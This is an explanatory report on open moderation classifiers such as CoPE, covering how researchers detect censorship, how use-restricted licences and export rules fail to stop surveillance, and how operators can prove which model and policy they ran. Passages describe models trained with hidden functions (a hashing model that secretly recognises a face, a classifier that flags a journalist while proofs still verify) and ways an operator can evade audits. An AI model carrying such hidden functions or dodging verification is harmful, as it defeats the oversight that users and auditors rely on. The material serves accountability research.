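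Researchers who study censorship usually start with its effects. One method is to save posts soon after they appear and check later which ones are gone. In a 2013 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts did this for nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services. They found that censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might encourage people to act together. Deletion records can reveal an unpublished policy. But these records omit posts that a filter blocks before publication, and they don't show whether a person or a machine made the decision.

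Test posts give the researcher more control. In 2014 the same team reported an experiment in which it wrote its own posts, submitted them at random to many Chinese sites and watched which ones appeared. It also set up a social media site in China and hired Chinese firms to install the censorship software that existing sites used. As a customer, the team got documentation and technical support, and learned about software options that test posts would not have revealed.

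Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has run controlled tests for message blocking on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Its researchers create a group chat with one account registered to a mainland Chinese phone number and two registered abroad, then send a text from one of the foreign accounts. If the other foreign account receives it and the Chinese one doesn't, a network failure is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers can then find the combination of words that triggers the block by removing parts of the text and resending it.

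These tests can attribute a block to WeChat and often to particular words. They can't identify the software behind the block or show whether a government official asked for it. When an app keeps its list of banned words on the user's device, as the streaming service YY did, Citizen Lab can extract the exact list and record when the company changes it. If an app stored an open classifier on the device, investigators could likewise extract the weights and compare them with those of the released model.

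Surveillance is harder to detect because the posts stay up. Citizen Lab tested for it on WeChat in 2020 with pairs of files, one politically sensitive and one harmless, that had the same hash. It sent the sensitive file only between accounts registered outside China, and WeChat then blocked the harmless file for a Chinese account. The most likely explanation was that WeChat had examined the sensitive file and added its hash to a blocklist. This was good evidence that WeChat monitored foreign users, but it did not show what kind of system had classified the file. The method also worked only because WeChat used the surveillance to add to a blocklist, so it would not detect a police force that used CoPE-B to rank people by their posts.

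Leaks and procurement documents can fill some of these gaps. A contract may name the supplier, the buyer and the task, although it does not prove that anyone used the product. A leaked configuration file may name the model and include the policy, but it may come from a trial. Even the detailed prompt in the dataset leaked from a Baidu server did not reveal who had built the system.

An investigator with a leaked configuration file could check it against test posts. Suppose the file names CoPE-B and contains a policy against criticism of the mayor. The investigator could post matched criticism and praise, see whether the critical posts disappear more often, and compare the removals with CoPE-B's outputs under the leaked policy. Agreement would be evidence that the file describes the system in use. To find out whether anyone was fined or arrested, the investigator would still need court records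 or testimony from the people whose posts disappeared.

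## Licences, usage policies and export rules

Suppose a leaked file and test posts have shown that a ministry uses CoPE to find its critics. Zentropi's options would depend partly on which version the ministry downloaded, because the company released CoPE's two generations under different terms.

### What a use-restricted licence contains

A use-restricted licence lets people copy and modify a model but forbids listed uses. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *From RAIL to Open RAIL* uses that name for licences that rule out certain applications of a model. According to OECD's *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, the "Open" variants also allow free use and redistribution. The letters at the end of a licence's name show what it covers: A for an application, M for a model and S for source code.

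The prohibitions usually appear in an annex. Seth Hays, writing for the think tank CEPA, counts about 13 in a typical annex, including bans on unlawful activity, discrimination, defamation and disinformation. Many also forbid law enforcement uses such as predicting that someone will commit a crime.

Another clause applies the list to later users. CompVis (2022), the research group behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, required anyone who redistributes the model or a modified version to include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their own agreements. If a company fine-tuned such a model and sold the result to a police contractor, the contractor would have to accept the same restrictions.

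The licensor also keeps some power to act on a breach. ccBitTorrent's licence, *ccBT RAIL*, reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". A host can do this by closing the user's account. When the weights are on someone else's computer, the licensor can declare that permission has ended but can't stop the model from working.

*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) notes that the Open RAIL-M licence requires a redistributor to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and does not make clear who could. Licences also differ in what they restrict. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences, including Llama 2's, and reduced them to 22 standard ones. Since then, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), other parties have added, removed and reworded clauses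 in their own licences. A developer who combines two models may therefore have to follow two different sets of restrictions.

### Apache 2.0 and the open-source rule

Apache 2.0 lets anyone run, change or sell the model for any purpose. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The permission is irrevocable, so a maintainer who regrets a release can put new terms on the next version but not on copies of the old one.

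The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that prohibit use in a particular field. A licence that bans use for surveillance therefore does not qualify, and neither does one that bans commercial use.

The rule has a practical reason as well as a principled one. In a talk at an Apache conference, Burch gave the example of the JSON licence, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Nobody could settle who decides what is evil, or whether the answer varies between countries and over time. After long debate, the Apache Software Foundation barred software under that licence from its projects, and developers had to switch to other versions. The foundation's rules exclude anything with a field-of-use restriction, so an Apache project could not include a classifier released under OpenRAIL, even to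 protect a forum.

A list of forbidden uses also reflects the views of whoever wrote it. Hays reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek omitted the usual limit on law enforcement from its V3 model's licence. Tencent added a ban on uses that disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards" of other countries. Hays warns that the ban could cover a description of the Cultural Revolution's atrocities, in which case the licence would restrict speech instead of protecting it.

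*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* found use-restricted licences on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face and open-source licences on 61.5%.

### CoPE's change of terms

People must accept Zentropi's conditions to get the *CoPE-A* files. The model card, dated December 2024, lists "surveillance applications" under prohibited uses. The list also includes tasks that require outside fact-checking, so it mixes an ethical limit with technical ones. The card does not define surveillance, so an employer that scans its staff's public posts for threats could plausibly call that moderation.

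A year later, Chakrabarti and colleagues described CoPE as released "under an OpenRAIL license". They suggested that developers of policy-following classifiers consider a variant called OpenRAIL-AMS, which explicitly bans mass surveillance and protects privacy, with definitions drawn from guidance by the UN Special Rapporteur. Later users would have to keep the restrictions and take responsibility for the model's outputs, and the licensor could restrict or update the model after a breach.

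This proposal would be clearer than the model card but possibly narrower. A police force that used CoPE to follow 50 local activists would be conducting surveillance, but it could argue that following 50 people is not mass surveillance.

In May 2026 Zentropi released the text version of CoPE-B under Apache 2.0. In the card for this version, Zentropi moves surveillance to a list of "discouraged uses" and acknowledges that the licence permits broad use. A ministry could therefore use the model for surveillance without breaching the licence.

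Zentropi's one stated reason for choosing Apache 2.0 is to give all AI-powered platforms access to tools that make the digital world more trustworthy. In the same passage, it invites researchers working on technical ways to reduce the dual-use risks of open trust and safety tools to collaborate. Neither the card nor ROOST's release announcement explains why the ban on surveillance became advice.

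The image version stayed under a commercial agreement, and Zentropi's card for it leaves open whether surveillance is prohibited or only discouraged.

The release of CoPE-B also weakens the ban in CoPE-A's licence. The ban still applies to CoPE-A, but anyone worried about breaching it can switch to CoPE-B, which has no such restriction and scores slightly higher on Zentropi's test.

### From a breach to a remedy

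Suppose two operators use CoPE-A for surveillance despite the ban. One is a foreign ministry looking for critics, and the other is an American company that monitors workers' social media posts for their employers. To stop either through the licence, Zentropi would have to succeed at five steps.

To enforce a licence, the licensor first has to learn of the breach, which is difficult when the model runs on the operator's own machines. A former employee might report a company for a breach, but an official who reported a government ministry could go to prison.

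Zentropi then has to prove the breach. During a lawsuit against the company, an American court can order it to hand over its records and the model files. These would be far better evidence than matching answers. The ministry would probably refuse to comply with such an order.

The third step is to show that Zentropi has a legal claim at all. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights are probably not protected by copyright in the United States. US copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets the individual numbers. The weights are also functional, more like a procedure than a text. A licence normally relies on copyright for enforcement, because someone who breaks its conditions loses permission to copy the work. Losing that permission has no effect if nobody needs it to copy the weights.

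Zentropi published CoPE-A as an adapter, a set of changes that users merge with Google's Gemma 2, so even a successful copyright claim might cover only the adapter.

Zentropi could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. The monitoring company agreed if it accepted the conditions on Hugging Face, but probably didn't if it got its copy from a contractor who left out the terms. Henderson and Lemley add that some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect. The workers and dissidents whose posts the operators scan aren't parties to the licence, so they usually couldn't sue under it.

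Fourth, Zentropi needs a court with power over the operator. Such a court is easy to find if the operator is the American company. A foreign state is generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, with exceptions such as commercial activity, and its own courts are unlikely to rule against its ministry. Hays notes that disputes over the Chinese licences he examined would go to Chinese courts, so an American who objects to how someone uses a Chinese model faces the same problem in reverse.

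Finally, the court has to order a useful remedy. Zentropi gave CoPE-A away, so it would struggle to show that the breach cost it money. An order to stop would be more useful, and the company in breach would probably obey it.

The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the earlier ones. If every step had an even chance,

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

of breaches would end in a remedy. If the chance were 80% at four of the steps and 50% at the third, where the law is unsettled, the result would be about 20%. These are illustrative numbers, but the ministry's case would probably fall well below the first figure because two of its steps are close to hopeless.

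The enforcement record up to the end of 2024 is not encouraging. Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, although some had suspended accounts. There were obvious cases to bring, since people used image generators to make fake nude pictures of real people even though the licences forbade it. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that did this, but the claim rested on California's consumer and business law rather than a model's licence. Meta sent takedown requests over unofficial copies of its first Llama model but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the requests.

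### Whether unenforced terms still help

The lawyer Kate Downing argued in a 2023 essay that AI licensing can't balance "open" with "responsible". CoPE illustrates the conflict, because free redistribution lets a forum get the model from anyone but also removes the link to the user that Zentropi would need to enforce a ban.

Chakrabarti and colleagues cite Downing and accept that these licences are hard to enforce, but argue that, on balance, explicit restrictions can still create more accountability in places that respect the rule of law.

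An open classifier makes more difference to small operators than to the worst censors. Many small operators are in countries with working courts, so a licence ban may be useful even though the worst censors are mostly elsewhere. A school district in such a country may also have lawyers who read licences before a purchase. A clear ban could stop a project at that stage, without a lawsuit and without Zentropi ever hearing of it. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and measuring it would be hard because cancelled projects leave little trace.

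The same caution can deter people the licence was meant to help. A human rights group that scans public posts for threats against dissidents is doing something close to surveillance, and a careful lawyer might advise it to choose another model. Henderson and Lemley see a similar danger for good-faith research. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, because a statute binds everyone, including people who never accepted a licence. This approach works for the American monitoring company but not for a ministry that writes its own statutes.

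### Restrictions lost in reuse

Even an enforceable ban has little effect if later users never see it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced what happens to licences as developers build models into software. They took about 9,100 popular models from Hugging Face, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that mentioned them, and checked that the code actually ran the model. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the program's files.

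The program's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of 362,424 such links. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, the category that includes use restrictions, and the program had a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache. Only 0.4% of the links from models with a machine-learning licence led to a program that also had one.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the law. Jewitt and colleagues assume that a program must include the model's terms even when its own code has a different licence. Many of the programs probably just name the model and fetch it from Hugging Face, where its original terms still appear. Under the compatibility rules of the European Union's licensing tool, the rate of conflicts was 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues say the rate is lower because that tool does not account for machine-learning licences.

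The number of legal breaches is uncertain, but someone who reads only the program's licence will not learn that the model inside it comes with a ban on surveillance. Many of the licence conflicts look fixable, since Jewitt and colleagues' software found a compatible licence for 86.4% of them. Warnings from such software would help careless developers but would not stop those who want to remove the restriction.

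Restrictions also disappear when people adapt existing models into new ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about 2 million models on Hugging Face and the licences of their descendants. Licences tended to change from commercial or restrictive ones to permissive ones and those that require sharing on the same terms. The researchers put licences in the order in which they usually replace one another, and seven of the first eight were commercial or restrictive, including versions of the Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL licences. They conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

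These changes happen in public, where a licensor could object. Someone who passes a file to a security agency has even less reason to keep the licence terms with it.

### The terms for Llama and gpt-oss

Meta's licence for Llama 4, which also covers Llama Guard 4, incorporates a long acceptable use policy. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, and if Meta ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete the model. OpenAI's usage policy for its gpt-oss models is separate from the licence. It is a couple of sentences long and asks users to comply with applicable law. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the larger classifier, describes the model as intended for safety uses and recommends ordinary gpt-oss for everything else, but the Apache 2.0 licence also permits other uses of the classifier.

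| Classifier | Main terms | Limit on surveillance | Does the limit pass to later users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A | OpenRAIL, according to the paper | Prohibited, but not defined | Yes, on paper |
| CoPE-B, text version | Apache 2.0 | Discouraged | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | None, beyond a stated purpose | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's licence and use policy | Indirect, through rules on espionage and personal data | Yes, on paper |

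Meta's policy forbids espionage and forbids collecting or inferring sensitive information about people without the rights that the law requires, but it does not ban surveillance by name. The rule on sensitive information could be a serious obstacle for a private company that profiles strangers, though a ministry can often satisfy it by citing a law that lets it monitor citizens.

OpenAI's rule has the same weakness to a greater degree. Applicable law might forbid a stalker to use the model, but it may require a platform to remove criticism of the government. Both sets of terms add the least protection where the law is repressive.

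A long policy can also exclude people it should protect. Meta doesn't license Llama 4's multimodal models to companies based in the European Union. Llama Guard 4 processes images as well as text, so a small European social network probably can't lawfully run it.

Llama 3.1 8B, the model named in the code for the Qianyue surveillance tool, has a similar use policy, but that policy did not contribute to the tool's discovery.

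### Export rules

Export controls are public law, so they don't depend on a user accepting any terms. As of 2025, they hardly applied to published content classifiers.

One way the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 controls surveillance technology is through a list of items that need an export licence. The list includes equipment for intercepting mobile phones, systems for monitoring internet traffic and software that police use to search intercepted communications. A model that labels a post under a written policy doesn't fit any of these descriptions. The list also exempts software in the public domain, meaning software available without restrictions on its further distribution.

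Article 5 of the regulation covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn that such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a purpose, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The public-domain exemption is part of the list, so it is unclear whether it applies to unlisted items.

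A content classifier would probably still fall outside Article 5 because the regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as one "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. In guidelines published in October 2024, the European Commission interpreted this to mean that covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the design, though not necessarily the only one. Mistral, a French company, designed Shieldstral for moderation. If another European company combined Shieldstral with software that collects dissidents' posts and links them to names, the finished product could meet the definition, and that company would need to check its customers.

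Controlling exports of the finished surveillance product rather than the classifier is sensible, because the product's purpose is much clearer. But the control doesn't cover a ministry that downloads the classifier and builds the rest itself, since no European company then exports a surveillance product.

American rules exempt published software more directly. The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction, and posting software on a public website is enough to qualify. The main exception is some encryption software. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on the weights of the most powerful AI models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule did not cover open models, and classifiers such as CoPE-B were far below its threshold in any case.

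The exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, not on what the model can do. The text version of CoPE-B is on a public website under Apache 2.0, so the export regulations don't apply to it. They do apply to the image version, which is available only to subscribers, although such a product probably needs no export licence for most customers. CoPE-A is harder to classify because anyone could apply for access, but its terms restricted use and redistribution.

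The difference matters most for buyers on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. In 2019 the Commerce Department added the Xinjiang region's police to it over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Zentropi would need a government licence to supply the police with the image version, but the police can download the text version without one.

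## Proving which classifier and which policy are in use

Even an operator that follows every licence term and export rule usually cannot prove it. Users can see that a post has disappeared, but they have to trust the operator's account of which classifier and policy it used.

Governance assurance is evidence, which an outsider can check, that an operator or maintainer follows its stated rules for developing, changing or using a model. It requires a specific claim, evidence for it, and someone with the access and skill to check that evidence. No evidence can settle a claim as vague as "We use this classifier responsibly", but a platform can replace it with narrower claims.

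| Claim | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| We run these weights | Attested hardware, or a proof for each answer | The model may be inaccurate |
| We apply this policy | A commitment published before the decision | The policy may be unfair |
| We delete only above this threshold | A commitment, plus evidence of the score | Staff may delete other posts by hand |
| We check all content this way | A record for every post | Some posts may have no record |
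| We record every change | A public append-only log | Another system may run outside the log |

Provenance tests try to identify a classifier without the operator's help. The methods in the table need the operator's cooperation but can give much stronger evidence.

### Signatures, commitments and logs

These methods rely on cryptographic hashes. Unlike a perceptual hash, a cryptographic hash changes completely if one character of a file changes. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same cryptographic hash.

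A maintainer signs a model by computing a hash of its weights and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that their copy is the one the maintainer released. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that attackers have exploited weaknesses in the supply of open models, for example by replacing a model with malware. A signature would let a forum detect a doctored copy of CoPE-B, but it doesn't show that the forum runs the file it downloaded.

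An operator can also sign each answer together with the name of the model that supposedly produced it, as Sharif proposes in a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The operator could still sign a false statement, but it could not later deny having made it.

A commitment fixes a text without revealing it. The platform publishes

c = H(policy, r)

where H is a cryptographic hash and r is a long random number. To open the commitment later, the platform reveals the policy and r, and anyone can recompute c. The platform can't substitute another policy, because it would need a different text that gives the same hash. The random number stops people from guessing what is inside. If a platform published a plain hash of its threshold, anyone could hash all 1,001 values from 0.000 to 1.000 and see which one matched.

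Commitments are useful for thresholds that may reasonably be kept private. A platform could commit to a threshold, use it for three months, switch to another and then reveal the old one. Spammers would learn only a threshold that is no longer in use, and authors could check whether the platform had kept to it.

An append-only log records the order of changes. Each entry includes the hash of everything before it:

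h(k) = H(h(k − 1), entry k)

If the platform edits an old entry, every later hash changes, and anyone who saved a recent hash can detect the edit. A dishonest platform could still keep two logs and show each to different people. Independent organisations can help prevent this by publishing the latest hash they have seen, so users can compare it with their own.

### One removal from start to finish

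Suppose a network with 1,000,000 posts a day uses CoPE-B, and its policy forbids only threats. It later adds a ban on insults about age and removes the post calling old people parasites. The author suspects that the network changed the rule afterwards to justify the removal. The network can answer the suspicion like this:

1. On 1 March, the network publishes a log entry with the hash of CoPE-B's weights, a commitment to version 1 of the policy and a commitment to its threshold, 0.95.
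2. On 10 June, it adds an entry with a commitment to version 2, which bans insults about age. Three outside organisations save the new hash of the log and the date.
3. On 12 June, CoPE-B gives the post a score of 0.97. The network deletes the post and writes a record with the time, the score, the policy version and a hash of the post combined with a random number.
4. That night, the network hashes the day's records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the network publishes the last hash, its root, in the log.
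5. The author appeals. The network sends the record, the text of version 2, the threshold, the random numbers and the 20 hashes that connect the record to the root.
6. The author's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the log and with the copies saved by the outside organisations.

A tree over a million records has about 20 levels, since 2^20 is roughly a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the path to the root takes only 640 bytes, and it reveals no other user's post.

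If everything matches, the author knows that version 2 existed two days before the removal and that the network named it as the reason on the day of the removal. The author doesn't yet know whether CoPE-B gave the post 0.97, because the network could have made up the score.

Open weights make this last step fairly easy. The author, or a digital rights group with a suitable chip, can run CoPE-B on the post under version 2 and compare the score. The scores may differ slightly because, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, the same model's output can vary with the software and how it groups requests. A score of 0.97 would probably stay above the 0.95 threshold on a rerun, but a score close to 0.95 might cross it.

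Rerunning the classifier doesn't work if the network has fine-tuned CoPE-B and keeps its version private, or if the policy contains a confidential list of code words. The network then needs another way to show which classifier and policy produced the score.

### Attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in an isolated area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program when it starts, and later signs that hash together with a hash of the input and the output. An outsider can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the public code and the chip maker's key.

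Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this method to show that a chatbot's answer had passed through a named open guardrail. They ran a program containing the guardrail step in a protected area on Amazon's cloud and tested it with Llama Guard 3. Each check took about 30% longer there, rising from 421 to 547 milliseconds. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to make and 5 to verify. The team altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the chatbot's answer in 210 trials, and verification caught every change.

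The program in the protected area sent each text to Llama Guard through an outside service, OpenRouter, and acted on the result. The attestation therefore covered the request but not the weights that OpenRouter used. To prove which weights it used, a network would have to run the classifier on attested hardware and include the hash of the weights in the signed statement.

Llama Guard also missed 46% of the unsafe texts in this test, and 41% of its flags were wrong. All these errors could come with valid attestations. Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could keep testing against the open guardrail until harmful answers got through. They also warn against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety.

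Attestation takes little enough computation for live moderation, but the user has to trust the hardware. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on the chip's design, trust in the vendor's signing system and an up-to-date list of expected hashes. Relying on the hardware is reasonable for most forums, but less reassuring when the operator is a government that might have influence over the chip maker or cloud provider.

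### Zero-knowledge proofs and what they cost

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed model produced a given output without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. The operator converts the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and proves it knows values that satisfy all of them.

Most of the calculation in a language model consists of long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, the usual way to prove that such a sum is correct. A sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds, so a million terms take about 20. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the operator replies with a short formula that must agree with the previous reply. An operator that started from a false total would need extremely lucky random numbers to stay consistent to the end. For steps that aren't sums, the operator proves that each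 input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

The operator has to account for every intermediate value, so proving takes far longer than running the model. But proving times have fallen quickly. zkLLM, published in 2024, needed more than 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which handles a 401-billion-parameter model, though only 16 billion parameters are active for any one token. Solberg's Sable followed the same month. Xia and colleagues also list Attestable, a company's system for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The table converts the published speeds to a common unit, but the systems ran on different chips and don't all prove the same thing.

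| System | Parameters | Seconds per 1,000 tokens | Size of one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 392 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 23 | 141 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 19 | 5 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 9 | 19 MB |

All of these models except zkLLM's are larger than CoPE-B, which has 26 billion parameters. With Sable, proving is still 41 to 50 times slower than running the model, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

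A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens, enough for a long policy and a post, costs 6.4 cents. The network in the example would pay $64,000 a day to prove its decisions on all 1,000,000 posts, or $64 a day to prove only the 1,000 decisions that authors contest. It can generate a proof after an author appeals, as long as it commits to the post, the policy and the model when it makes the decision. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) recommends using a much smaller system in a similar way, for important individual decisions, later audits and random samples, but not for live conversation.

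CoPE suits these systems because its whole answer is one token. By default, FlashProve proves only the model's most likely next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. But picking the likelier of 0 and 1 amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so a network that deletes only when the score is above 0.95 would have to prove the score as well. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the proof must cover the whole reply. Sable provides such a proof, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs of replies with hidden reasoning.

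Sable and FlashProve also lose some accuracy because they replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some answers. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A choice between 0 and 1 would probably change much less often than a choice among thousands of words, but the labels on borderline posts could still change. The network would have to reset its threshold and use the whole-number version for all its moderation, so that the proof covers the model that made the decision.

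Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that a private model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which is 20 days of appeals in the example. This doesn't matter for CoPE-B, but a private second classifier would need a true zero-knowledge system such as FlashProve.

Some methods reduce computation by proving less. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the operator first commits to its calculation and then proves only a sample of the model's layers. This method has been used on a model with 70 billion parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a model's intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. These methods give weaker guarantees, because an operator that cheats in a small part of the calculation may go undetected.

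### What happened with private hash matching

The best test of public verification so far comes from a system that matches pictures against a list. A messaging service with end-to-end encryption can't read its users' messages, so it can't compare their pictures with a list of known child sexual abuse images. Kulshrestha and Mayer (2021), in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, designed and tested a way to do the comparison anyway. In one version, the service learns about matches but not about other pictures, and users learn neither the list's contents nor whether anything matched.

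That secrecy protects the list from offenders, but it also keeps users from knowing what the service is looking for. The method works the same way whatever the pictures show, so a government could have the service add protest leaflets to the list, and the software would report them too. Kulshrestha and Mayer warned that their own system could be repurposed like this. In a *Washington Post* article, summarised by their research centre, Princeton CITP, they compared their system to Apple's and called the technology dangerous.

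Apple announced its system in August 2021. According to Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021), Apple would compare users' iCloud photos with a list from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. If an account had enough matches, Apple's staff would look at the pictures and decide whether to report the user. The article criticised the lack of accountability. Critics objected that users had to trust Apple and whoever compiled the list, though few disputed the mathematics.

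Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, then designed three checks for the public:

1. Outside groups certify that they approve the list, and users can verify the certificates.
2. The service proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing the list.
3. Users eventually get a notice if one of their pictures matched by mistake.

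If child-protection groups in several countries all had to approve the list, a single government would find it much harder to secretly add a leaflet. An activist could also ask for proof that a particular leaflet was not on the list. Scheffler and colleagues call their methods practical and efficient, but they don't think technology alone can settle whether to trust the list or the software.

Apple never used the system, so nobody knows whether the three checks would have satisfied the critics. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) quotes the company's August 2023 explanation that it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy.

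Certifying the list would not have been enough if the matching software was itself a trained model. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained such a model both to find copies of known images and to recognise one chosen person's face. An attacker can switch on the face recognition by adding a single illegal-looking picture to the list, and an auditor who inspected every picture would see only apparently illegal images. The model then identified new photos of the target 67% of the time and still found copies as well as before. It ignored other people's faces, so an ordinary test for face recognition would probably have missed the hidden function.

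### What carries over to classifiers

An inspector can go through a list of a million images one by one, but a content classifier has no list to inspect and gives an answer for every possible post.

Certification of the kind used for lists of illegal pictures would only partly work for classifiers. Outside groups could sign the hash of CoPE-B's weights and the text of a platform's policy, and the policy is easier to inspect than a list of illegal pictures because anyone can lawfully read it. But the groups can't read the weights in the same way. A developer could train a classifier to flag posts that mention a certain journalist, whatever the policy says, and the signature, the attestation and the zero-knowledge proof would still be valid because the model did produce those answers.

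For a classifier, the proof that lawful content is absent becomes a proof about test posts. A platform could prove that its committed classifier allows 500 lawful posts chosen by a civil liberties group, including criticism of the platform itself, but this would give little assurance about any other post. Pinneri and Louizos found that rewording alone changed some guardrails' answers, so the platform might allow a complaint about the president and delete a paraphrase of it.

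The notice to users may be the most useful of the three for moderation. A hash match is a mistake if the picture isn't a copy of one on the list, which is a question of fact. Whether a post breaks a rule on harassment is a judgment, so a platform can't wait until it knows a flag was wrong before sending a notice. It would have to tell users about every flag that had consequences for their posts, even if it only made a post less visible. An immediate notice could warn a scammer or someone who shares abuse images, so the platform would have to delay some notices until an investigation was over.

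### What random checks can miss

Suppose the network secretly applies a second policy, such as deleting posts about a strike at its own offices, to a share q of all posts. An auditor picks posts at random and compares what happened to each one with the published policy. The chance that n checks all miss the hidden policy is

(1 − q)^n

To find it with 95% probability, the auditor needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

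n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

The auditor needs about 3,000 checks if the hidden policy affects 1 post in 1,000, and about 3 million if it affects 1 in 1,000,000. With a Sable proof for each check, the cost rises from about $190 to $190,000. The larger sample equals three days of the network's entire traffic, while the policy removes one post a day.

After 3,000 checks without a problem, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the hidden policy affects fewer than 1 post in 1,000. On this network, that still allows for almost 1,000 secret deletions a day.

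The auditor needs far fewer checks if they correctly guess what the hidden policy is about. If posts about the network's labour disputes make up 1 in 1,000 of all posts, and the hidden policy deletes 1 in 1,000 of those, then 3,000 checks within that topic are as likely to find a deletion as 3 million across the network. But an auditor is unlikely to guess that a policy targets ten particular journalists.

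The calculation also assumes that the network can't influence the sample. The network has to commit to a complete list of posts before the auditor picks any, and the auditor's choice should depend on a random number published after that commitment. Otherwise the network could prepare clean records for the posts it expected the auditor to check.

It is hard to guarantee that the list of records is complete. People who post can help by checking that the day's tree includes a record of their own post, and someone whose post vanished without a record has good evidence of a breach. But if the network exempts a politician's allies from its rules, the allies have no reason to report their missing records. To find such omissions, the auditor would need to collect public posts independently and ask the network for their records.

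Random checks don't detect surveillance if the posts stay up. A network could pass every check while sending a copy of each political post to the police.

### Unwilling operators and repressive policies

Governance assurance does almost nothing about the worst uses of open classifiers, because it needs a willing operator. A ministry that downloads CoPE-B to look for dissidents will not publish a log, and no one can make its computers produce a proof.

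Such evidence can still help people decide which operators to trust. A school district that buys a moderation service could require a log and proofs in the contract, and a regulator could require them of large platforms. Zentropi could require them of customers who use its gated version of CoPE-B, with whom it already has agreements. If most large services offered proofs, it would be a mild warning sign if one refused. A refusal would mean much less from a volunteer forum, which may lack the money or the skills. Before requiring any of this, a regulator would also need to decide who checks the evidence, which is a matter for institutional audits.

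The other objection is that proving a repressive policy was applied doesn't make it less repressive. If a government platform commits to a ban on criticism of the president and proves that CoPE-B applied it to every post, the critics are no better off, and a green "verified" mark might make the system look fair. A ministry and a retirement forum with the same policy could also produce the same proofs, regardless of what the ministry later did to the people who wrote the posts.

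Supporters of these proofs can reply that they make a bad policy harder to deny. An author whose criticism disappeared would have the text of the rule and the date it took effect, and could take both to a court, a journalist or a foreign government. This is useful where officials claim to remove only spam, but much less so where the ban on criticism is already public law.

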